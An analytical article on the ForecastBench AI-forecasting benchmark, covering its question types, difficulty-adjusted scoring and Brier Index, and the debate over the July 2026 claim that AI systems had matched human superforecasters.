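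ForecastBench's researchers partly agree, and describe market questions as in some ways the better test of human-like forecasting. Good Judgment replies that many of these are "dataset questions in market clothing". Its *Not So Fast* gives as examples whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment objects that these questions can be resolved from sports databases and climate records, but this confuses checking an answer with predicting it. Anyone can look up how many goals Messi scored, but forecasting the number requires judgments about his fitness, his role in the team and how far Argentina will get. The temperature question supports Good Judgment's point better, because a forecaster could rely mostly on climate data and a statistical model.

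Good Judgment's point about familiarity is stronger. The templates are public and rarely change, so developers can prepare for them. A team could give its system a table of normal temperatures for each French weather station and gain points on a tenth of the questions without improving its forecasts of anything else.

Karger and colleagues say that such a large set of questions allows precise comparisons. Generated questions are also reproducible, and their answers are rarely disputed. Good Judgment would rather have public and private decision-makers nominate the topics. That would make the questions more relevant, but it would be hard to get hundreds of them every two weeks, and the most important ones might take years to resolve.

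A large sample makes a score more precise, but only for the kinds of question in the sample. In ForecastBench's first results, doing well on one half of the questions didn't guarantee doing well on the other. Among the ten best entries, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best score on dataset questions, 0.162 (lower is better), but scored 0.106 on market questions. GPT-4o had the best market score, 0.069, but scored 0.186 on dataset questions. Both models had seen the market prices, so GPT-4o may have done better on market questions just by staying closer to those prices. Their overall scores differed by only 0.006, which hides how differently they performed. Most readers will see the overall score, because it is the default in the chart that the research group Epoch AI publishes. A high rank on ForecastBench is good evidence of skill with regular data series and popular betting topics, but much weaker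 evidence of skill in a crisis without precedent.

### What yes/no questions leave out

ForecastBench uses only yes/no questions, even when the underlying data is numeric. Someone who expects a share price to rise by 1% and someone who expects it to double might both give a 60% chance of a rise, and they would get the same score. For many decisions, the size of the change matters more than its direction.

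Single yes/no questions also don't test whether a forecaster understands how events depend on each other. In 2024 each round included 500 combination questions, which paired two ordinary questions and asked for the probability that both events would happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. For example, a forecaster asked about a record high in the US stock market and a US recession has to account for the link between them. According to slides by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), each model made about 11,250 forecasts per round in total.

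On a question set that included combinations, the best model scored 0.130, much worse than the superforecasters' 0.076. The superforecasters never saw the combinations. The researchers multiplied their forecasts for the separate events, as if the events were unrelated. The current rounds of 500 questions leave combinations out, so ForecastBench no longer directly tests how well models handle them.

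Other tests use more formats. Besides the numeric and multiple-choice questions that Metaculus asks, there are questions about when something will happen, which the benchmark in *Introducing FOReCAst* (2025) includes. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, tested eleven models on 1,000 numeric questions that they generated from news articles. The models had to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. A forecaster could always succeed by giving an enormous range, so the researchers also used an interval score, which for a 90% range is

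width + 20 × (distance by which the answer falls outside the range).

Lower scores are better. One question asked for the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which was 117.6 million ounces. A range of 100 to 130 would score 30. A range of 120 to 130 is narrower but misses by 2.4, so it would score 10 + 20 × 2.4 = 58.

The factor of 20 rewards forecasters for reporting their honest range. Raising the upper limit by one unit adds 1 to the width but reduces the penalty by 20 if the answer lies above the range. This improves the expected score if the chance of an answer above the range is more than 5%. The same applies at the lower end, so the best range leaves out 5% on each side and contains the answer 90% of the time. Qin and Andriushchenko apply the formula to logarithms, which stops questions with very large numbers from dominating the average.

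With access to an archive of news articles, every model gave ranges that were too narrow. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of answers inside its ranges, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had only 61.5%. Most models' ranges contained over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. The models gave wider ranges on questions where their estimates were worse, but not wide enough.

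The exact percentages are less reliable, because some of the questions don't require forecasting. One of the three published examples asks how many people died in the Air India crash of June 2025, and another asks how much annual climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide by 2035. The news archive runs from January to August 2025, and both the crash and the climate agreement had happened by the end of it. Questions with known answers make the models look better calibrated than they are. The climate question also doesn't specify a unit, and its recorded answer is just 300, but unclear units make the models look worse calibrated.

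QuantSightBench has no human forecasters, so it can't show whether people would do better than the models. In spring 2026, Metaculus's top bots scored slightly higher than its professionals on numeric questions, though the difference could easily have been chance. Models can be overconfident about numbers and still match skilled people if those people are overconfident too.

ForecastBench's researchers announced new dataset questions and quantile questions for autumn 2026. In a quantile question, the forecaster gives a value that they believe the outcome has a given chance, such as 10% or 90%, of falling below. The existing data series would suit this format well. For example, forecasters could estimate how warm Abbeville is likely to get, as well as whether it will be warmer.

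## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions: ForecastBench's scoring

ForecastBench releases new questions every two weeks, so a model released in 2026 never answers the open questions that a 2024 model answered. The superforecasters on its leaderboard forecast only once, on 21 July 2024. When Bastani and colleagues compared them with GPT-4.5 in October 2025, the superforecasters and the model had answered no questions in common.

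The first leaderboard ranked forecasters by raw Brier score, which was fair because they had all answered the same questions. Once forecasters had answered different questions, their average scores reflected question difficulty as well as skill. *An IRT forecasting model* describes the same problem in tournaments where people choose their own questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance in a backtest on ForecastBench questions.

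### How the better forecaster gets the worse score

Suppose every question in 2024 is about an event with a 10% chance of happening, and an older model forecasts 20% each time. By the formula for the expected Brier score, it gets

(0.20 − 0.10)² + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.10.

In 2026 each event has a 30% chance of happening, and a newer model forecasts exactly 30%. Its expected score is 0 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Nobody without foreknowledge could expect a better score on those questions, but the newer model's score is more than twice as bad as the older one's.

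The newer model might have scored worse because it is a worse forecaster, because its questions were harder, or both. The two scores alone fit any mix of these explanations equally well, so separating them requires a forecaster who answered both sets of questions.

### Linking two forecasters through a third

For dataset questions, ForecastBench uses a two-way fixed-effects model, a standard tool in economics. It treats each Brier score as a sum:

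score = μ + forecaster effect + question effect + error.

Here μ is an overall average. A forecaster effect below zero means the forecaster is better than average, and a question effect above zero means the question is harder than average. Each set of effects has to add up to zero. Otherwise the solution would not be unique, because adding 0.05 to every forecaster effect and subtracting it from every question effect would fit the scores just as well.

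A reference model that entered in both years and was always 20 percentage points too high would forecast 30% in 2024, for an expected score of 0.13, and 50% in 2026, for an expected score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | 2024 questions | 2026 questions | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.10 | did not enter | 0.16 |
| Newer model | did not enter | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Reference model | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

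The reference model scored 0.12 worse in 2026. The fixed-effects model attributes the whole change to the questions, so the question effects are −0.06 for 2024 and +0.06 for 2026. Subtracting these from the raw scores gives the last column. The newer model's adjusted score is 0.01 better than the older one's, which is correct because the older model's constant error of 10 percentage points adds exactly 0.10² = 0.01 to its score.

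Two subtractions give the same answer, since the older model beat the reference by 0.03 and the newer one by 0.04. Real data include many reference models, and no solution fits every score exactly, so a computer finds the effects that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

### How much depends on the link

This problem arises in Murphy's comparison of a new forecasting agent with three systems that had entered ForecastBench in the autumn of 2025. Of the questions used, xAI's Grok 4.20 had answered only those from October, and Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B only those from November. Grok scored 70.5 on the Brier Index (higher is better) and Foresight 69.3, a raw lead of 1.2 points for Grok.

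Three other forecasters covered both months, and each can serve as the link: Murphy's agent, an ensemble from the company Cassi AI, and a simple baseline that used market prices and historical base rates but no language model.

| Link | October score | November score | Grok's implied lead over Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's agent | 71.9 | 74.9 | 4.2 |
| Cassi | 71.0 | 70.8 | 1.0 |
| Prices and base rates | 69.0 | 70.8 | 3.0 |

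Murphy's agent scored much better in November, which makes Foresight's November score look less impressive. Cassi scored about the same in both months. Grok's lead ranges from 1 to 4 points depending on which model is used to link the months, even though each month had 200 questions. A single reference model is a weak basis for comparison because anything unusual in its performance changes the result.

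ForecastBench has many links because its operators run a set of current models in every round. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, counts 342 model set-ups over 25 rounds, each combining one model with one kind of prompt. If one set-up performs unusually badly one month, the others outweigh it.

Comparisons between forecasters are more precise when more parallel links connect them, but less precise when the chain of links is longer. The superforecasters share questions with the models of July 2024, some of those models share questions with later ones, and so on. If each step in a chain has an independent standard error of 0.01, a comparison across four steps has a standard error of 0.02, which is as large as the gap Bastani and colleagues reported between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that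 confidence in the ranking falls as the overlap shrinks.

### Why old models have to leave

The method assumes that a reference model's skill stays the same, but a model's knowledge of the world goes out of date. Suppose the reference model in the first example got worse by 0.02 between 2024 and 2026 for this reason, and so scored 0.27 on the later questions. The fixed-effects model would attribute the decline to harder questions and estimate the newer model's lead over the older one at 0.03, three times the true lead.

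This error always favours newer forecasters, so adding more ageing models wouldn't cancel it out. ForecastBench therefore stops using a model to estimate question difficulty a year after the model's training cutoff, as Dominus reports. Metaculus has a similar one-year limit on its model leaderboard. Some bias remains because a model also loses some accuracy during that year, but the limit stops the bias from growing as the benchmark ages.

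### Measuring difficulty by the market's error

Market questions come with a forecaster who is present in every round, namely the market. The tournament leaderboard takes the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due as the question's difficulty. (For questions from Metaculus, the community forecast stands in for a price.)

If the price is 80% and the event doesn't happen, the difficulty is 0.64. A forecaster who said 70% has a Brier score of 0.49 and an adjusted score of 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market, and zero means the two did equally well.

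The method can compare a forecast from 2024 with one made this month without a chain of models to link them. But it assumes the market is always equally accurate. If prices became more accurate over the years, perhaps because traders used better models, a forecaster of constant skill would appear to get worse.

ForecastBench also measures difficulty with a market price that is ten days newer than the one it shows to entrants. On 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found that the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. An entrant with no other source of information is therefore at a disadvantage against the market. This affects everyone in a round alike, but it could distort comparisons between rounds if some ten-day periods bring much more news than others.

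Subtracting the market's error doesn't change the ranking within a round, because if everyone answers the same questions, everyone's average falls by the same amount. Vaticinus Research proves this in one line of algebra and also checked it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench data, getting the same order every time. The adjustment affects only comparisons between forecasters who answered different questions, such as the comparison with the superforecasters.

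### Three leaderboards

ForecastBench publishes three leaderboards, and people often quote one as if it were another.

| Leaderboard | Entrants | Questions scored | Difficulty of market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | New systems, after about ten days | Dataset only | Not needed |
| Baseline | Models without tools or market prices | Both | Two-way fixed effects |
| Tournament | Any system, after 50 days, and the human groups | Both | The market's squared error |

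The baseline leaderboard is meant to track improvement in the models themselves. The institute told Dominus that it uses fixed effects there because models without tools or market prices are at a disadvantage, and the market would be the wrong standard for them. The institute plans to retire this leaderboard.

The choice of method affects whether difficulty estimates change over time. Over five days in August 2026, none of the 2,987 estimates for market questions changed on the tournament leaderboard, while all 2,987 changed on the baseline leaderboard. Fixed effects depend on everyone's results, so an entrant's adjusted score can still change long after an event is over, as other forecasts are added.

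The preliminary leaderboard gives quick results, but they can be short-lived. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard. By mid-April, only one did, according to Good Judgment. ForecastBench's July update describes early results as robust, based on the institute's own analysis, but a change like this suggests caution about small leads.

### The wait and the missing forecasts

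ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking new models because their early scores are unstable. According to Dominus's summary of the institute's analysis of market questions, the stability of the ranking levels off at a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means an unchanged order. After 50 days, about 70% of the models in the top quarter stay there. The ranking is therefore stable enough to tell strong systems from weak ones, but a model's exact rank when it first appears means little.

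An entrant could also improve its average by skipping the questions it finds hardest. To appear on the leaderboard, a model must therefore answer at least 95% of the questions, and the scoring program replaces any missing forecast with 50%.

How much a missing forecast lowers an entrant's standing depends on the question. Share prices are so unpredictable that Murphy's agent scored 49.6 on them, about the same as always answering 50%, so an entrant does about as well by skipping these questions. On a market question priced at 3%, a filled-in 50% brings a penalty of about 0.25 if the event doesn't happen, compared with 0.0009 for copying the price. If all the missing 5% were of this kind, the entrant's average on market questions would be about 0.0125 worse. A technical failure can therefore noticeably lower a good system's rank, although entrants can no longer win by skipping questions.

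### Does the adjustment find the right order?

The institute's researchers tested each ranking method on simulated forecasters whose true order they knew, because nobody knows the true skill of real forecasters. They gave the simulated forecasters different sets of questions and checked how well each method recovered the order. Dominus gives the results as Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when they are identical.

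| Ranking method | Correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Absolute Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

A Brier skill score measures a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, while Metaculus's peer score depends on who else entered.

The raw score's correlation of 0.64 is strong evidence against using it to compare forecasters who answered different questions. It is less certain that the adjusted score would beat the other two methods in real tournaments, because that depends on how closely the simulated forecasters resemble real ones. The researchers did include scenarios in which different questions were hard for the market and for the forecasters. Even so, a correlation of 0.91 leaves room for errors in the order of forecasters ranked next to each other, which is what most arguments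 about the leaderboard concern.

### From the adjusted score to the Brier Index

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index instead of a Brier score. Kučinskas and colleagues define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

The superforecasters' overall Brier score of 0.086 at the time gave an index of 70.6. Someone who gave a probability of 70.6% to the correct answer on every question would get the same index. The index is not the percentage of questions they got right. A forecaster who always gives 51% to the correct answer favors the correct answer every time but has an index of 51.

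Because the index uses the square root of the Brier score, the same improvement in Brier score adds more points when the score is already good. An improvement from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 point to the index, and one from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4. Steady progress in the Brier score therefore looks like accelerating progress in the index. When the institute switched measures, its projected date for models to match superforecasters moved by two months without any new forecasts.

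To calculate an overall index, the leaderboard averages the Brier scores for dataset and market questions before taking the square root. On 20 April 2026 the superforecasters had Brier scores of about 0.130 on dataset questions and 0.039 on market questions, which gave them an overall index of 70.9. Their indices for the two question types were 63.9 and 80.3, which average 72.1. Murphy averages the indices instead, and notes that this can produce a different ranking, so his overall figures are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

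An adjusted score can be negative, and a negative number has no real square root. The scoring program therefore adds back the average difficulty of all the resolved questions before it calculates the index. Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' market score for August 2026 this way:

1. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. The difference is −0.0173.
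2. The average difficulty of all resolved market questions was 0.0769. Adding it gives 0.0596.
3. The square root of 0.0596 is 0.244, so the index is (1 − 0.244) × 100 = 75.6.

Without adjustment, the superforecasters' index on those 57 questions would have been 71.2. The published 75.6 is an estimate of how they would have done on the average market question in the pool, although they saw almost none of the pool's market questions.

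### Why the superforecasters' score fell

In April 2026 the same calculation gave the superforecasters a score of 80.3 on market questions. By August their score had fallen by 4.7 points, although they had made no forecasts since July 2024.

| Date | Superforecasters' adjusted score | Average difficulty | Sum | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2026 | −0.0173 | 0.0561 | 0.0388 | 80.3 |
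| 10 August 2026 | −0.0173 | 0.0769 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |

Only the average difficulty changed. More market questions had resolved, the market had done worse on them, and the average rose by 37%. (One more of the superforecasters' own questions also resolved in July, which Dominus expects to have made only a marginal difference.)

The superforecasters' overall index also fell. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* puts it at 69.3 in July, down from 70.9 in April. If their dataset score stayed at 63.9, the fall in their market score would explain nearly all of this drop.

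On any one date, the leaderboard adds the same average difficulty to everyone's score, so the drift doesn't affect the ranking. But scores from different dates aren't comparable. In August, the leading system's market index was 76.6, above the superforecasters' 75.6 on the same day. Comparing it with their 80.3 from April would wrongly suggest that the system was well behind.

The drift also changes how large a gap appears. In April, Good Judgment converted the leading market scores of 80.3 and 75.8 back into Brier scores and correctly calculated from these published figures that the best AI system's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. If both sides' adjusted scores had stayed the same until August, the higher average difficulty would have reduced the difference to 33%. Such percentages depend on the questions in the pool, so they are a poor measure of relative skill.

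Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score. The superforecasters' −0.0173 means that they beat the market by 0.0173 per question, and this score doesn't change as other people's questions resolve. The institute could also fix the average difficulty at its value on a chosen date, which would keep the familiar scale. Plots of the leaderboard's history have to account for another break, because its data file contains Brier scores until 4 March 2026 and index values afterwards under the same column names. The values become hundreds of times larger, and higher becomes better.

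### The error about proper scoring

When Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the index, they argued that it was strictly proper because it always rises when the Brier score falls. A reader objected in the comments that this isn't enough. With only one question, the square root of the squared error is the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration.

The Forecasting Research Institute thanked the reader for spotting the mistake and published an addendum explaining why it doesn't affect the ranking.

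The mistake matters little in practice because the program averages the Brier scores before it takes the square root. With many questions, luck barely changes the average, and the square root curve is almost straight over such a narrow range. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks in proportion to the number of questions. A forecaster who answers 100 independent questions and believes each event has a 70% chance does best by reporting about 70.2%. The incentive shrinks less if the questions are correlated, because luck averages out less, but an entrant would still gain far more from better forecasts than from such small exaggerations.

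### Are hard questions equally hard for everyone?

Subtracting a question's difficulty is fair only if a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score. That isn't true of a program that always answers 50%, because its raw Brier score is 0.25 on every question. With the question effects from the earlier example, its adjusted score would be 0.31 if it entered in 2024 and 0.19 if it entered in 2026. The same forecasts would put it far behind the reference model in 2024 and tie with it in 2026.

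Dominus tested this on ForecastBench's market questions. If the assumption held, the average forecaster's Brier score would be 0.10 higher on a question whose market error was 0.10 higher. The actual increase was 0.067. Part of this shortfall is expected from selection, because the market was unlucky or wrong on the questions where its error was largest, and a forecaster who disagreed with it even slightly will often have scored better on them.

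A second test avoids that problem because it sorts questions by the market price, which is known before the outcome. Across 423,396 forecasts, the average entrant did best relative to the market when the price was near 50% and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. The difference between these two groups was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. So an average forecaster whose questions were unusually uncertain would get an adjusted score better than it deserved.

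The superforecasters don't seem to have benefited. The effect is smaller among strong forecasters, at 0.013 for the 90 entries that beat the market or were statistically indistinguishable from it. The superforecasters also had more questions with mid-range prices than the pool and fewer with prices near 0% or 100%, but the effects of these two differences nearly cancelled out. When Dominus reweighted the questions to match the pool, the superforecasters' adjusted score improved slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This is reassuring about the market half of the comparison, but it doesn't test the dataset half, which relies on fixed effects and the chain of models.

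Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school tests, can relax the assumption. It estimates each question's difficulty and its discrimination, or how well it separates strong forecasters from weak ones. This makes the model more flexible, but it has to estimate more quantities from the same outcomes.

### Asking the same questions again

The most reliable remedy is to have both forecasters answer the same questions. In the earlier comparison, Murphy's agent scored 73.3 over October and November, while Grok scored 70.5 in October alone. On the October questions that both answered, the agent's lead was 1.4 points instead of 2.8 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). The other half of the apparent lead came from the agent's better results in November.

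The agent's lead over Foresight instead grew, from 4.0 points to 5.6, when Murphy used only the November questions. Neither correction required estimating difficulty, since each question's difficulty cancels out when both sides have answered it.

Running the same models in every round makes such comparisons possible. But developers withdraw old models, and the training data of those that remain becomes more out of date. A new model that beats a two-year-old one on today's questions may reason better or may just have more recent training data. To compare the two models as they were at release, researchers need an estimate of how hard the questions each one answered were.

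Retesting people is harder because it means recruiting them again. The institute describes its comparison with the 2024 superforecasters as an extrapolation that grows less reliable over time, and Good Judgment calls the human score a frozen snapshot. A new superforecaster round, planned for autumn 2026, would have people and current models answer the same questions for the first time in two years. Until those questions resolve, every claim about whether people or models are ahead on ForecastBench depends on the adjustment.

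## The July 2026 claim that AI had matched superforecasters

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters on ForecastBench. It was responding to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Astral Codex Ten earlier that month in which the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the best people and the best bots were "too close to clearly tell apart".

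### What the institute reported

The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models. The institute tested whether the superforecasters' overall lead over each top system could be due to chance. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi therefore trailed the superforecasters by roughly a quarter of a standard error, and the others trailed by about one.

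None of these gaps is statistically significant, but the test could have missed a fairly large one. In August, Dominus calculated confidence intervals for the market questions. The superforecasters beat the market price by 0.0173 per question (interval 0.0016 to 0.0354), and Cassi beat it by 0.0220 (interval 0.0055 to 0.0403). Because the two answered different questions, their errors are roughly independent, and the difference between their margins has a standard error of about 0.012.

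Market questions make up half of the overall score, so they alone add about 0.006 to the standard error of the overall comparison. Even if the dataset half had no error, the superforecasters would have needed an overall lead of about 0.010 for a significant result. The institute had estimated that the best models improve by 0.016 a year, so a lead of 0.010 equals seven or eight months of progress. The July result is therefore consistent with the best system being either half a year behind the superforecasters or slightly ahead of them.

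The institute also reported that Cassi was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. One anonymous entry also ranked above them. The institute values these questions because they often call for judgment about one-off events. But Cassi's lead was only 0.0047, and the superforecasters' score was based on 57 resolved questions. If the superforecasters had given one event that happened a 70% chance instead of 40%, the lead would have disappeared.

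The evidence on dataset questions was stronger. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, up from one shortly before. Many of these submissions answered the same questions, so a lucky set of questions could have raised several of their scores at once.

ForecastBench included several of these caveats in its announcement. It said that many confidence intervals overlapped substantially, that the results could shift as more questions resolved, and that the results were more consistent with parity than with a win for AI. By September the gap was tiny. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gave the superforecasters' Brier Index as 68.9 and the best AI's as 68.8, a difference of roughly 0.0006 in Brier score.

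### The projected dates

The institute had predicted this in 2024, when Karger and colleagues plotted models' accuracy against the computing power used to train them and projected that a model would match superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 95% interval ran from about 10²⁶ to nearly 10²⁹, almost a thousandfold, so the estimate was little use for planning.

Shortly before October 2025, the commentator Nate Silver guessed that parity was 10 to 15 years away, while the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one or two. Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' scores and sided with Cowen. The following January, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds updated the projection in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which put the remaining gap at 0.017.

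| | All questions | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected in October 2025 | November 2026 | June 2026 | March 2026 |
| 95% interval | December 2025 to January 2028 | November 2025 to April 2027 | March 2025 to December 2028 |
| Projected in January 2026 | November 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| AI first level or ahead | Not by September 2026 | May 2026 | Late June 2026 |

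Both overall dates are later than the dates for either half, probably because different models led on each half. In October, OpenAI's o3 was best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was best on market questions, but a single system has to be good at both to match the superforecasters overall.

The projections have held up well so far, but the July announcement used an easier standard. The projected date is when the trend line reaches the superforecasters' score. A system can become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters well before that, and this happens earlier when there are fewer questions.

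Adopting the Brier Index in March 2026 could move the overall date by two months, as a straight line through two models' scores shows. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released 23 months later, scored 0.101. At that pace, a model would match the superforecasters' score of 0.081 about 15 months after GPT-4.5. On the index, the same three scores are 63.8, 68.2 and 71.5, and the same method gives 17 months.

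Kučinskas and colleagues say they have no strong evidence that progress is closer to a straight line on one scale than on the other. They also point out that the trends are based on a few models over about two years, and that the published intervals cover only the uncertainty in fitting the line, not the possibility that progress speeds up or stalls.

Other forecasters expected AI to take longer. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many of those who expected an early win also thought it wouldn't mean much. One wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

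That is a fair worry about any claim based on whichever system scores highest. If ten systems were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score among them would be about 1.5 standard errors too good on average. The effect is smaller when systems answer the same questions, because luck then moves their scores together, but it is still larger than the quarter of a standard error that separated Cassi from the superforecasters.

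### Thirty-nine people in July 2024

The human forecasts in the comparison come from one nine-day exercise. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters and gave each of them 20 random questions from a set of 200. Each dataset question required forecasts for eight dates, so a typical participant had to supply nearly 100 probabilities. About halfway through, the researchers let participants see each other's forecasts and reasoning, discuss the questions, and answer extra ones.

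Each question got at least three forecasts and about eight on average. The 20 assigned questions account for only about four of those eight, so the participants must have volunteered the rest. The benchmark is the median forecast on each question.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has published the most detailed criticism of the parity claim. It mainly objects that the institute compares a human score from 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. Developers can adjust their systems every two weeks, while the superforecasters had one attempt at an unfamiliar format.

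Good Judgment also describes the participants as working "largely alone, with minimal updating". It had earlier written that they did not work in teams at all, but there was a group stage in which they exchanged comments for a few days. With 20 or more questions per person, this was much more limited than the collaboration in the standing teams of the original Good Judgment Project. Good Judgment says that even its most basic paid jobs use at least 16 superforecasters per question, along with red teams (people assigned to attack the forecast) and updates as news arrives.

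The lack of updating doesn't favour AI in itself, since the AI systems also submit only one set of forecasts per round. But it means ForecastBench can't show whether people or AI systems are better at revising their forecasts, and a client who wants to know whether a war will spread needs a forecast that changes sensibly from week to week.

Timing could have given AI a small advantage. The superforecasters had nine days to answer, while AI developers get the questions in the last 24 hours. A superforecaster who answered early and never updated the forecast would have missed several days of news. On ForecastBench's market questions, ten days of news improved the market's Brier score by 0.0076, which is more than Cassi's lead over the superforecasters. It is unclear how many participants left old forecasts in place.

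Good Judgment's other evidence is weaker. It says that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small. It also says that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat bots "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in the two latest seasons.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, but he doesn't think AI's recent successes prove that it equals the best human forecasters. In 2025 he had argued that language models couldn't compete with them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in August 2026, de Neufville (2026) wrote that he now thought the models were close, but he compared their recent successes to exhibition matches.

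The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 in response to the complaint about the old baseline. Harford reported that it was gathering more human forecasts, but it had published no results by early December. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July post as evidence of parity, after talking to people at the institute. Once the new forecasts are collected, the market questions will still take time to resolve. More than two years after the first round, only 57 of its 90 market questions had resolved.

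Good Judgment expects another round like the last to "merely reset the clock". That seems too harsh, because shared questions would remove the need to extrapolate across two years of models. They wouldn't show whether a proper team with time to update its forecasts would do better. To test that, Good Judgment wants a continuing contest on questions that decision-makers nominate.

### One forecaster or a crowd

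When the institute published its October 2025 results, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Bastani and colleagues were comparing a single model with the median of a crowd. The reader suggested comparing one model with one person, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.097. Their average forecast is 70%, which scores 0.09. The improvement always equals the variance of the forecasts, so the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. Taking the median usually helps too, but isn't guaranteed to.

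The 68.9 is the score of the group's median forecast, so it is misleading to attribute it to "the typical superforecaster", as Harford does. A typical individual would probably have scored lower. If so, the best AI systems may already be well ahead of most superforecasters working alone. The institute's posts don't include individual scores for the 39.

By July the leading AI systems were combining forecasts too. xAI's earlier entry averaged eight forecasts from its Grok model for each question, and Cassi's earlier entry combined forecasts from o3 and GPT-5. So the reader's objection applies much more to GPT-4.5 in 2025 than to the parity claim, and some of the progress between the two dates came from better systems around the models. The institute's own runs in October 2025 used basic prompts without access to news, which Bastani and colleagues warned probably understated what language models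 could do.

A larger human crowd might not change much. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, eight forecasters are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones and sixteen are equivalent to 1.9, by the same formula as for correlated questions. Good Judgment's complaint about having too few people per question therefore seems less serious than its complaint about teamwork, because teamwork could improve each person's forecast.

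Someone deciding which forecaster to hire would reasonably care about price, and matching the two sides by cost would heavily favour AI. Alexander estimates that hiring a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. When he asked FutureSearch's system Astral Codex Ten's test question, whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, the forecast took five minutes and cost $8. The system gave a probability of 7%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Nobody will know for a long time who was right.

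### The market price in the prompt

ForecastBench gives many entrants a recent market price, called the freeze value, with each market question. In the 2024 results, the best model given freeze values scored 0.122 on the questions that people also answered, and the best model without them scored 0.136 (lower is better).

Some models did little more than repeat the price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point. The researchers called this a shortcut that "reveals little about underlying capabilities". Good Judgment complains that the issue wasn't revisited in the July announcement.

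Dominus worked out what score copying would earn. On 11 August 2026 the market price on the due date had an average Brier score of 0.0769, and the older price in the prompt scores 0.0076 worse. A forecaster who copied it on every question would therefore have an expected Brier score of 0.0845, or an index of

(1 − √0.0845) × 100 ≈ 70.9.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
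| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| The institute's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The institute's own models, without it | 51.5 |

Submitting the number in the prompt would have earned a market score of 70.9, which Dominus calls the copier line. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 were at or below it, so most entrants could have improved their market score by copying that number.

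The last two rows come from the institute's own models, which it runs on the same questions with and without the price. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs, and the median gain was 15.7 points. The models did barely better without it than if they had answered 50% every time. Even when they had the price, they did worse than the price alone, so their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate on average. But these models had no search tools, and a system that can read the news should lose much less accuracy without the price.

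Dominus also tested 527 entries individually, including many that aren't on the public leaderboard. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test used the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes these entries as losing to the older price they were given. An entry that copied the older price exactly would be expected to lose by 0.0076 per question, so some of the 442 may have lost only because their price was out of date.

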